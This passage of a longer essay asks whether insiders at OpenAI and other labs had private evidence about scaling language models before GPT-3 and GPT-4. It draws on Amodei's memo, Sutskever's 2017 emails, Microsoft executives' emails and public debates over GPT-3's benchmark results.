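Amodei wrote his conclusions up in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*, in early 2026. The memo was about AI in general, and language models were only one of its subjects. Its thesis was that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

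1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long the training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word, or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning
6. normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a sensible range
7. conditioning, a related matter of numerical stability, so that training runs smoothly

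Amodei says the idea is basically the same as Sutton's in *The Bitter Lesson*. But his list is more practical, because a lab can use it to decide where to look when a bigger model disappoints. He gives GPT-1 as an example of the third item. GPT-1 was trained on fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not make it much better at predicting other kinds of text. That changed with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the web. A lab using the list would respond to GPT-1's weakness by broadening the data, while another lab might have given up on the method.

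No text of the memo appears to be public, so his memory is the only source for its contents. A copy may still turn up, since a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while he worked there, according to Tech Brew.

Amodei's dates don't quite fit together. He says that he has held the hypothesis since 2017, that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and that Sutton's essay followed a couple of years later. But OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 and Sutton published in March 2019, so a memo written just after the release would have preceded the essay by only nine months. Amodei may be dating GPT-1 from when staff had results, before the public did. In the same interview he speaks of Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017. He may also be off by a year.

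The date matters for this dispute because a memo from the autumn of 2017 would predate both the Baidu scaling paper and OpenAI's *AI and compute*. By the summer of 2018 both were public, and someone who had read them could have written down at least the first two items without inside help from OpenAI. Whichever date is right, Amodei's description of the memo includes no forecast with numbers, such as how big a language model would need to be or what it would do.

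### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2017

The emails of OpenAI's founders are better evidence than memory because they are dated. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post about its legal fight with Musk, who had co-chaired the organisation until February 2018. The company chose the emails to support its side, and some passages are blacked out, but the emails still show what Sutskever was telling Musk at the time.

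Sutskever did not sound like a believer in scaling in February 2016, when he told Musk that AI was out of reach because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that big clusters of machines were well worth having but "play a less important role" than the ideas of top people.

By 12 June 2017 he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that until recently a large cluster could only run many small experiments at once, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors to run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could manage in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

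His example was Dota. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the simple one-against-one version of the game with extremely small networks. More computing power improved the play. The full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk wrote back the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

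Greg Brockman, another founder, testified about the Dota project in May 2026. The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026) quotes him as saying that the first bot ran on 16 cores, and that each week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good. He said they kept expecting the gains to peter out, but that never happened. Going from 16 cores to the 1,000 in Sutskever's email takes about six doublings. OpenAI Five, the later system for the full game, used 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, or about 13 doublings from the original 16 cores.

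That is a striking run if Brockman's memory is right, but he was speaking nine years later, in a trial over what OpenAI had become. It also isn't clear what "twice as good" means for a game. In an email from the time, Sutskever made only the weaker claim that more computing power made the bot better.

A month after that update, on 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument. He wrote that neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI and had been right all along, but had needed modern hardware. He said breakthroughs tended to come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because people lose track of slower experiments, so hardware speed limited what anyone could discover. He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs. Spending would then have to grow exponentially each year,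 but he had "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work.

He gave no calculation for the ten billion dollars, which was more than 800 times the purchase he was proposing. The rest of the email combines private evidence, such as OpenAI's latest Dota results, with published papers, including one from Facebook on spreading the training of an image model over 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. It also includes what reads like trade gossip, such as the guess that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs.

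This is among the best documents supporting the view that believers had inside knowledge. In mid-2017 the people running OpenAI were privately telling Musk that computing power was the bottleneck and that they should plan for billions of dollars. *AI and compute* gave the public a similar picture of exponential growth ten months later.

They planned to use the computing power for self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other. The June update has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". In July Sutskever predicted that in as little as four years an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was a real chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected to find that algorithm by running competitive simulations for another two to four years. He did not propose training a very large model to predict text in either email. The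 emails mention language mainly when discussing programs that were learning to develop their own language, and in a forecast about chatbots.

The July email is also a rare private forecast by a believer that outsiders can now check. Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbot prediction had arguably come true, thanks to GPT-3. He also promised a complete solution to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of August 2017, but OpenAI did not deliver one. He expected neural network hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, but it improved far more slowly.

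Part of this is salesmanship, since Sutskever was asking for money. Still, he had full access to the lab's results, and he got the general direction right but most of the particulars wrong. He also listed several key ideas that were still missing, including a way for a system to apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. GPT-3 later made some headway on that, mostly through size. So in 2017 even he seems to have underestimated what simply scaling up a language model would do.

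### How many months ahead the staff were

The dates allow a rough estimate of how long OpenAI's staff had each result to themselves.

| Result | When staff had it | When outsiders got it | Staff's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power keeps improving Dota play | By 12 June 2017 | 8 November 2017 | About 5 months |
| GPT-1 | After June 2017 | June 2018 | Under a year |
| Scaling laws | During 2019, probably by late September | January 2020 | 4 to 12 months |
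| GPT-3 | After October 2019 | May 2020 | Under 7 months |

The public date in the Dota row comes from a podcast, Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), in which the team said that the fastest way to improve was usually to try scaling the algorithms they already had. GPT-1 is a transformer, a design that Google's researchers did not publish until June 2017, so Radford can't have had GPT-1 results much before then.

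Kaplan and colleagues write in their scaling laws paper that the MIT group's similar study came out after they had finished their own work. The MIT study appeared in late September 2019, so if the statement is literally true, OpenAI had the laws about four months before publishing them. Amodei, one of the paper's authors, told Patel in 2026 that he first saw the scaling in 2019, which would make the lead at most about a year.

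The GPT-3 row is the least certain. OpenAI later said the model's training text ended in October 2019, so training cannot have finished before then. The paper came out seven months later. Training and testing must have taken much of that time, so two to four months of private knowledge seems a fair guess.

Press reporting from the period doesn't narrow this down. The journalist Karen Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, wrote that one of OpenAI's biggest secrets was its next project, and that the company had kept interns out of the meeting where it announced the project to staff. Her sources described a system that would learn from images, text and other data with massive computing power, and said that the leadership saw it as the most promising route to AGI. This description doesn't fully match GPT-3, which learned from text alone.

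An outsider made the same mistake a year earlier. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* reviews forecasts that assumed GPT-3 would be the model that combined images and text. A commenter replied that OpenAI had been running that project in parallel, while GPT-3 turned out to be a scaled-up GPT-2. Staff were in a position to know which model the lab would train next, and an outsider who was right about scaling could still get the forecast wrong without knowing that.

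These leads were short compared with how long the argument over scaling lasted. In November 2019 almost nobody except members of Kaplan's team could have forecast GPT-3's loss, but by February 2020 anyone could. Yet by Branwen's account, researchers showed little interest even in the GPT-3 paper when it came out that May. A head start of four months, or even twelve, explains who knew first but not why people with access to the same papers kept disagreeing.

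### What was public and what stayed private

OpenAI published a lot in these years, partly to help with recruitment. In a January 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being for this reason. He added that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that it was fine not to share the science.

So an attentive outsider could pick up much of the inside view. The Y Combinator podcast was one source, and OpenAI disclosed the hardware behind OpenAI Five at the time. OpenAI's Foresight Team, which studied what drives progress in AI, also published its main findings. According to the introduction to *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, these included the growth in computing power and an estimate that better algorithms had made systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks since 2012.

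Even the evidence that Amodei has singled out as decisive was public. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, the investor Anjney Midha asked him what had given him so much confidence in scaling, and he named GPT-2. His team gave the model a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, and it produced French. The translation was terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Amodei thought it was the beginning of something amazing, because the model had picked up the pattern and there was no obvious limit to how far one could scale it. Other people, he says, saw a bot that translated really badly. The GPT-2 paper described this kind of experiment in February 2019, including its poor score, so the people who were unimpressed had much the same result to look at.

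Other information did stay inside the labs. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power. An outsider who knew this would have seen how seriously OpenAI's leaders took scaling, but not whether they were right to. Brockman testified that OpenAI decided against releasing its Dota technology, partly because its rival DeepMind was working on a similar project for another game and "had nothing" yet. Some colleagues thought Amodei was too keen to keep the technology's potential secret.

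The most valuable private evidence probably came from working with a model directly. A test score counts only right answers, so scores on addition may stay near zero as models grow, then jump suddenly. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei pointed out that the probability a model assigns to the right answer may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before the score moves. Someone with access to the model can measure that probability and see the ability coming. Outsiders could do this with the full GPT-2 after November 2019, but not with any larger model OpenAI had trained since.

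GPT-3's programming is the clearest case. Amodei told Midha he was really surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, including ones it could not have copied from anywhere. He also knew that Python made up only about 0.1 to 1 percent of the text OpenAI had scraped, and that nobody had done any special work on it. If the model could learn that much from so little, a bigger model trained on more code ought to be far better. Brown and colleagues reported no programming test in the GPT-3 paper. For a while, then, staff knew more than readers of the paper did. They had good evidence of a very useful ability and reason to expect it to improve greatly. This helped them forecast GPT-3's successors but not GPT-3 itself, since they had to train the model to find out.

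### What the insiders still did not know

Amodei told Patel that a model's loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, but that particular abilities are very hard to foresee. He compared this to the weather, which is predictable on average but not on a particular day. When he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he said, it was hard to tell at what point a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Before GPT-3 existed, then, insiders were in much the same position on the capability claim as a careful reader of Kaplan's paper, with a reliable curve for loss and a strong hunch about abilities.

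Amodei has given different accounts of how strong the hunch was. In 2023 he told Midha that the team's view at the time of GPT-2 was that next-word prediction "just absolutely has to work". In 2026 he told Patel that in 2019 he wasn't sure, and that it was "a 50/50 thing". The two accounts may be about different claims. The 2026 interview was about whether AI would reach the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", a much stronger claim than that the next model would be better than the last. If the accounts conflict, the admission of doubt deserves more weight, because people who turned out to be right tend to remember having been sure, and by 2023 Amodei was running a company whose investors were betting on scaling.

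Amodei then drew a partly mistaken conclusion from GPT-3. When he looked at it and at the first models his team built at Anthropic, he thought they had captured the essence of language. He expected further scaling to keep working, but he wondered whether it would be more efficient to use the next round of computing power for reinforcement learning, perhaps as much as for predicting text. Predicting text turned out to have much further to go, and he told Patel that he "was not prescient" in this area. He underrated the gains that came after GPT-3 even though he had access to the model, much as Branwen, reading from outside, had underrated the gains from scaling up to it.

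People with inside access also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and Hao reported in early 2020 that their estimates differed widely, with half the lab betting on 15 years or less. Musk had seen the research updates and talked to the researchers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk called an early predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better. Musk may well have been right about that model.

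## The view that conviction mattered more than information

Inside access did not persuade Musk, and cases like his suggest another explanation of why the believers turned out to be right. On this view, insiders and well-read outsiders had much the same evidence, but only the believers trusted it enough to act on it.

Sutskever gave the best-known version in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from early 2020. He said that people in machine learning hadn't thought neural networks could do much. The field already had the ideas but was short of data and computing power. Once it had both, it still needed what he called conviction, meaning confidence that the existing methods would work if someone combined them with enough data and computing power.

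This is weaker support than it looks, because Sutskever was explaining why neural networks had taken off over the previous ten years, starting with image recognition. He had in mind hand-labelled data, which GPT-3 did not need. Branwen turned the remark into an argument about language models by quoting it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to open his discussion of whether other labs would follow OpenAI. Sutskever also told Fridman that the doubters had been pretty rational, since for a long time neural networks were not the best method for almost anything, and that the argument ended only when hard tests produced undeniable evidence.

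Amodei gave a more modest explanation in 2023, when Patel asked him why so few people who knew about the successes in speech and games had concluded that the same approach would work for everything. "I genuinely don't know," he replied. He guessed that others were "very focused on solving the problem in front of them", such as the shortage of data in robotics, and said his own obsession with scaling may just have been random. He also granted that a few years earlier there had been a plausible case that language models would never learn to reason or program, though he hadn't believed it.

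If Amodei is right, the others were asking a different question rather than weighing the evidence for scaling and rejecting it, so the difference was more one of attention than of courage. His account is hard to check because he doesn't name any of them.

### Starting odds and stakes

Two people can read the same paper correctly and rationally come away with different beliefs, because they started with different ones. Suppose a scaling result is five times more likely if bigger models gain new abilities than if they don't. A reader who began at even odds that they do should end at 5 to 1, or 83 percent. A reader who began at 1 to 50 should end at 1 to 10, or 9 percent.

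Temperament may explain part of a believer's starting odds, but Amodei had seen the scaling pattern in speech, games and robotics before he bet on language models. Someone who met him in 2018 might have attributed his confidence to character, when much of it came from information he had collected earlier. So it is easy to mistake inside knowledge for conviction.

A lab could build GPT-3 while doubting that it would work. If the training cost $5 million, as Branwen estimated, a lab that thought a successful GPT-3 would be worth $500 million should have gone ahead at any chance of success above 1 percent. The research behind the final training run cost much more, but even at $50 million the threshold would be only 10 percent. Amodei remembers giving even scaling's larger promise 50/50 odds in 2019, far better than the bet required. Another lab could decline because it saw little use for a program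 that predicts text, however good.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks the believers succeeded because they had access to inside knowledge. It had two leading labs, Google Brain and the London company DeepMind, and its researchers had invented the transformer. Amodei spent a year at Google Brain between Baidu and OpenAI, as he mentions in an interview.

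After GPT-3 came out, Branwen asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* why neither Google Brain nor DeepMind had built it first. "They aren't stupid," he wrote, and they had the hardware, the budgets and the people. He concluded that they did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did. He thought competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

He gives a different reason for each lab. He thought Google Brain was too practical and would build a huge model mainly if it expected to use something like it in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind held what he calls the weak scaling hypothesis. It expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithms, reproducing the abilities of a mammal's brain one module at a time, and it valued computing power as a tool for that search. A lab with this plan will spend heavily on a method that has already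 solved a hard problem, as DeepMind did with its programs for Go and StarCraft, but it is much less likely to make an ordinary text predictor a hundred times larger to find out what happens.

A lack of money can't be the explanation, since DeepMind had already used so much computing power on AlphaGo Zero. Branwen also pointed out that nobody seemed to be following even after the GPT-3 paper. By 26 October 2020, 152 days later, no other group had published a non-sparse model bigger than Turing-NLG.

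But Branwen worked at neither lab, and he was guessing at their beliefs from what they published. His guess about DeepMind went out of date almost at once. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, but did not announce it until a year later. Branwen had predicted that OpenAI's competitors would be too set in their ways to change course until it was too late, but he later acknowledged that both labs had moved a long way towards scaling after GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly.

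DeepMind's quick change of course counts against the conviction view. Its researchers' characters probably did not change in the summer of 2020, but they now had the GPT-3 paper. Branwen himself quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. If the same is true of GPT-3, only OpenAI's staff had the crucial information before May 2020, and they had it because they had run the experiment.

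Google hadn't rejected large models. Its T5 had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI and DeepMind were also in different positions, as Branwen admits. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own methods, so it had little to lose if scaling failed. DeepMind had Google's money behind it and could go slowly. Even if both labs had thought scaling equally likely to work, OpenAI would have had more reason to bet on it.

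Baidu may be a better example for the conviction view than either Google lab. Its researchers published the first of the scaling results in 2017, so the company did not need anyone else's evidence. Yet it had published nothing near GPT-3's size when Branwen was counting the days. He suspected that Chinese companies had so much money available for surveillance technology and online shopping that they neglected other areas. His explanation is again about what a company wanted from AI, and is little evidence of whether its managers believed the curves.

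### Microsoft's doubts in 2017 and 2018

Microsoft is the best-documented case, because Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit made many emails from Microsoft executives public in 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes from one long thread that ran from August 2017 to January 2018.

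Under a 2016 deal, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 million for $60 million worth of cloud computing, which it used up fast. In August 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for about $300 million more at list prices, to build programs that could play the full version of Dota 2. He predicted "major new breakthroughs". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, replied that the cost made the idea a non-starter, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

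In January 2018, Microsoft executives were arguing about whether OpenAI deserved a bigger deal. Harry Shum, who led AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist, had suggested working together on AI that extends human intellect but sensed little interest. He suspected that the Dota project came from Musk's wish to show AI crushing people. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it would help Microsoft get ahead if OpenAI shared it.

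A defender of the conviction view can say that these Microsoft executives had good information and still failed to see its significance. Their head of AI research had been inside OpenAI's lab. They knew from their own records how much computing OpenAI was using, and Nadella remarked that none of Microsoft's own teams or other customers were pushing AI at the same level. They had also heard a version of the insiders' forecast, because Nadella mentioned that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs.

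I doubt the emails can bear that much weight.

Nadella complained that he lacked information, and Sherwood News notes that Microsoft was getting no access to the underlying technology. Shum's visit was around January 2017, months before Google's transformer paper and well over a year before GPT-1, so he could not have seen anything like GPT-3. In February 2016, Sutskever had told Musk in another of the emails that OpenAI published that "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now". GPT-2, which gave Amodei his confidence in scaling, came a year after the Microsoft thread ended.

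The executives were also making a commercial decision. Altman wanted a huge discount for a project about a video game, and someone who believed in scaling could reasonably have refused. Scott wrote that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very quickly, but he wasn't sure that was worth the price. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then "land with some big new innovation", so he evidently thought a breakthrough was possible.

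### Scott's change of mind in 2019

Seventeen months later, Scott reversed himself. On 12 June 2019 he and Nadella exchanged emails titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), and Scott's message also went to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The exchange, much of it blacked out, became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*), two years before the 2018 thread did.

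Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and that this "was a mistake". The labs had used the infrastructure they built for games to make language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

His example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. It learns by filling in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next word. Microsoft had Google's design but still needed about six months to train the large version, because its infrastructure wasn't up to the task. That version has 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2. Google had already had BERT for at least six months, so by Scott's reckoning it had gained a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. He could see the results in Google Search, which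 had jumped 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, whose suggestions for finishing a sentence were "getting scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, the same day and told her it explained why he wanted to do the deal. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had an option to invest another $1 billion, and it received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

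Most of the evidence that persuaded Scott was public. Anyone could read the BERT paper or use Gmail. According to the notes to a later Sequoia Capital interview, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, the BERT paper was what convinced him that Microsoft was moving too slowly. The private evidence was Microsoft's own difficulty in replicating BERT, which any company could have discovered by trying.

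Scott's email is about whether Microsoft could keep up, and its legible parts contain no forecast of what a model a hundred times larger would do. Nadella later testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. Scott has called the partnership "basically a bet" on a team that understood AI was a game of scaling, as Business Insider reported. Both men said this after ChatGPT had made the investment look brilliant, and Nadella said it in a lawsuit in which Microsoft was a defendant. Hood noted at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money by selling it cloud computing, which made the $1 billion investment less risky than it sounds.

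Gates had the same email as Nadella and opposed the deal. Nadella recalls a warning that he would burn the billion dollars, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). This is the closest thing in the record to two people with one piece of evidence and opposite conclusions. Even so, Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, which is an objection to betting on OpenAI and could come from someone who thought large models had a great future. (Gates changed his mind about OpenAI when he saw GPT-4.)

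The events after the deal support the conviction view better than the emails do. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony in 2026. Microsoft's own researchers announced Turing-NLG in February 2020, eight months after Scott's email. It was 50 times the size of the BERT model that had given the company so much trouble, and bigger than any non-sparse language model published before it. Microsoft had thought it was years behind, but it caught up in model size within months once its leaders cared about it. It had apparently lagged more because large models were a low priority than because it lacked the ability to build them.

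### Access and belief before GPT-3

The table sorts some documented people and groups by what they could see and what they concluded.

| | Expected scaling to keep paying off | Doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen unreleased work at OpenAI | Sutskever (emails of June and July 2017); Amodei (internal memo, 2017 or 2018) | Shum (visit around January 2017, email of January 2018); some OpenAI staff (before the Dota project) |
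| Relied on published evidence | Moravec (1998); the MIT group that predicted the loss of large models from small ones (2019) | Branwen, about models far beyond 100 billion parameters (early 2020); the researchers who called more hardware and data "not the path forward" (by May 2020) |

Every cell of the table has someone in it, so access to OpenAI was neither necessary for belief nor enough to produce it. This is the best general argument for the conviction view, but the entries are less comparable than they look. Moravec forecast cheap computing and the MIT group forecast loss, so neither predicted what GPT-3 could do. Shum had seen inside the lab before it had a language model worth showing.

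Some of OpenAI's own staff had doubts of a different kind. *The Scaling Hypothesis* includes an interview with Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, who remembers some colleagues saying before the Dota project that reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Others said that the existing methods had no chance at the game. They were surprised that those methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale, and Zaremba says "it's a very different story now".

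A table like this also can't show proportions. All four cells would still have entries if half the people inside OpenAI believed in scaling and only one in a hundred outside did. Branwen describes academic researchers in 2020 as almost totally uninterested in large models, so belief was probably far more common inside OpenAI. Some of that gap must be self-selection, since people who already believed in scaling had good reason to apply to OpenAI, but the surviving records don't show how much.

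Scott's case avoids this problem because it compares the same person at two different times. In January 2018 he wrote that supplying OpenAI with GPUs "isn't interesting for us at all", and by June 2019 he was "very, very worried" about the gap between Microsoft and Google. His temperament presumably stayed the same over those seventeen months, while the evidence changed a great deal.

Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), is probably the most famous skeptic inside a large lab. The table omits him because his best-known criticisms of scaling up language models came after GPT-3, when everyone could read the same paper. He had also long shared one of OpenAI's main premises. He compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. GPT-3 learned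 from unlabelled text, and Branwen took it as a sign that this kind of learning was working. LeCun disagreed, as did some careful outside readers, including the blogger nostalgebraist, who found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. These disagreements are good evidence that people can draw different conclusions from the same results, but they came too late to explain who foresaw GPT-3.

### Seeing a result and producing one

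Scott changed his mind after his company spent six months failing to do what Google had done, and Zaremba's colleagues changed theirs when the Dota programs kept improving. Shum, who was only visiting, was not persuaded. Even Sutskever, who had expected large transformers to write well, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when you see GPT-2's text "with your own eyes, it's something else". These cases suggest that running an experiment persuades people in a way that a tour or a paper doesn't. Google's researchers are the main counterexample, since they had run many large experiments without rushing to build a GPT-3.

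People can also draw the wrong lesson from first-hand experience. Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was a graduate student at Berkeley when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came to talk about them in about 1981. Norvig and his friends liked the idea so much that they built one from scratch. It solved a couple of toy problems, but when they gave it a real one, it ran overnight and for another day without finding a solution, and they gave up. Branwen calculates in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the attempt used less computing than a GPU from 2020 performs in a thousandth of a second. More conviction would not have helped the students, because at that speed the machine could have run for years and still made almost no progress.

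Conviction is also easier to admire in hindsight. Sutskever made his 2017 forecast about robotics as confidently as he asked for more GPUs, but only the request looks wise now.

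## Whether published work pointed to GPT-4

Anyone trying to foresee GPT-4 had far more evidence than someone trying to foresee GPT-3. In May 2020 OpenAI published results showing that GPT-3, a much larger version of GPT-2, was better. Outsiders gradually got to use GPT-3 too, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released free models with 2.7 billion and about 6 billion parameters, and in May 2022 Facebook shared a model as large as GPT-3 with researchers.

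Yet the blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a Tumblr account with posts written by a GPT-2 model, still expected to be disappointed. He had followed each new paper closely and expected loss to keep falling as models grew, but he doubted that this would make them much smarter.

### Flat test scores and smooth loss

Within days of the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist (2020) published a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He complained that the new model was only a bigger GPT-2. In his view GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, because it showed the power of large transformers when people didn't know about it, and by 2020 everybody did. (He later admitted that he had mistaken his own opinion for a consensus.)

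His best evidence came from an appendix to OpenAI's paper. Brown and colleagues had tested eight models of increasing size on dozens of tasks, and the appendix plots the scores for each task. On many plots, the few-shot curve had almost levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores that much smaller models reached after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. He named WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, and thought most of the reading-comprehension tests looked the same. On other plots, the scores varied so much that the benefit of size could have been large or close to nothing. Scores on translation and a few reasoning tests did keep improving with size.

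WiC was the worst case. Its questions are yes-or-no, and GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, about what random guessing would get. A fine-tuned version of Google's BERT, with one five-hundredth of the parameters, scored almost 70 percent.

Loss had fallen smoothly all the way up to GPT-3, so a reader with both sets of curves could fully accept the claim about loss and still doubt the claim about capabilities.

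nostalgebraist also questioned what the few-shot tests measured. OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in front of each arithmetic question. A model that can add needs at most a hint that addition is wanted, so it's hard to say what the fiftieth sum tells it that the forty-ninth didn't. A model that worked out the rules of addition from the examples alone would have a general ability to reason, which he thought unlikely in a program trained on text.

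### The replies in 2020

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, replied that OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that scaling up the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and had now confirmed this. nostalgebraist agreed that the trends had continued. They disagreed about how much the confirmation should matter to someone who already expected that result.

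After GPT-3, another commenter was 90 percent confident that language models could be scaled up, compared with 60 percent before, but put the chance of some sort of transformative AI within five years at only about 30 percent, up from about 20. In odds, the first estimate rose sixfold and the second about 1.7 times. So even an enthusiast thought GPT-3 was strong evidence that scaling worked but fairly weak evidence that it would lead to transformative AI within five years.

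The reply that later events best support came from a commenter called dxu. A flat curve can mean that transformers are unsuited to a task, so more size will never help, or that 175 billion parameters are still too few and the score will jump at some larger size. dxu listed eight tests on which scores seemed to have jumped already within the range of sizes OpenAI tried. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores barely moved between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 175 billion. Arithmetic scores were mostly flat up to 6.7 billion.

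nostalgebraist went back to the plots and saw noise, the sort of bouncing around that happens when each point rests on too little data. A fair-minded reader could have sided with either of them in June 2020. Only a larger model could settle it, and no outsider had one.

One early hint came from a commenter, who pointed out that Matt Brockman had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC by rewording the question, without extra training. The flat scores on that test were at least partly due to how OpenAI had worded it, as had been the case with LAMBADA.

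In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, from late 2020, Lukas Finnveden plotted the same scores against loss instead of model size, after rescaling them so that guessing counted as zero and the best plausible performance as 100. Plotted this way, scores on most tests improved smoothly and at similar rates, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic. Skeptics could find plenty of support in plots of single tests, but combining the tests, as Finnveden did, was a better way to forecast the next model's general level.

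### The argument that larger models might disappoint

nostalgebraist set out the fuller case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which he wrote in July 2021 and posted unfinished that November. He rebuilt the believers' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until it reaches the true randomness in human text.
3. A model that good would have most human abilities, since predicting a textbook or a debate between economists perfectly requires them.
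4. Each affordable increase in scale makes the model noticeably smarter.

He accepted the first three. The fourth is about how quickly models improve with more compute. Believers are right to care about the curves if a model needs ten times the compute to become noticeably smarter, but not if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times.

Believers relied on the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence that models were getting smarter fast enough. nostalgebraist thought nobody had measured that jump properly. Few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT on most of the tests. Either GPT-3 was far smarter than those tests could reveal, or having 500 times as many parameters as BERT had added almost nothing, and no one could find out which by prompting it.

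He also argued that a higher few-shot score mixes two improvements, doing the task better and guessing better which task is intended. A writer called janus had tested GPT-3 on translation from French. Without worked examples, it often failed by not translating at all, for instance by printing another French phrase. The examples seemed to help mainly by making clear that a translation was wanted, rather than by improving GPT-3's ability to translate.

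This point also supports the believers, though nostalgebraist used it mostly against them. If GPT-3 could already translate without examples, the few-shot scores understated its ability, and other flat curves might too.

The rest of his case came from experience. He had read tens of thousands of samples from his Tumblr bot, which had written more than 80,000 posts, and had upgraded it in stages from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion. He couldn't name a new skill that any of those upgrades had brought. He found only that the bigger models went on for longer before writing something absurd. He quoted a GPT-3 sample that begins as an accurate encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, shifts to an invented plot in which the headmaster Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital, and ends as a short film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make that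 kind of mistake a little less often.

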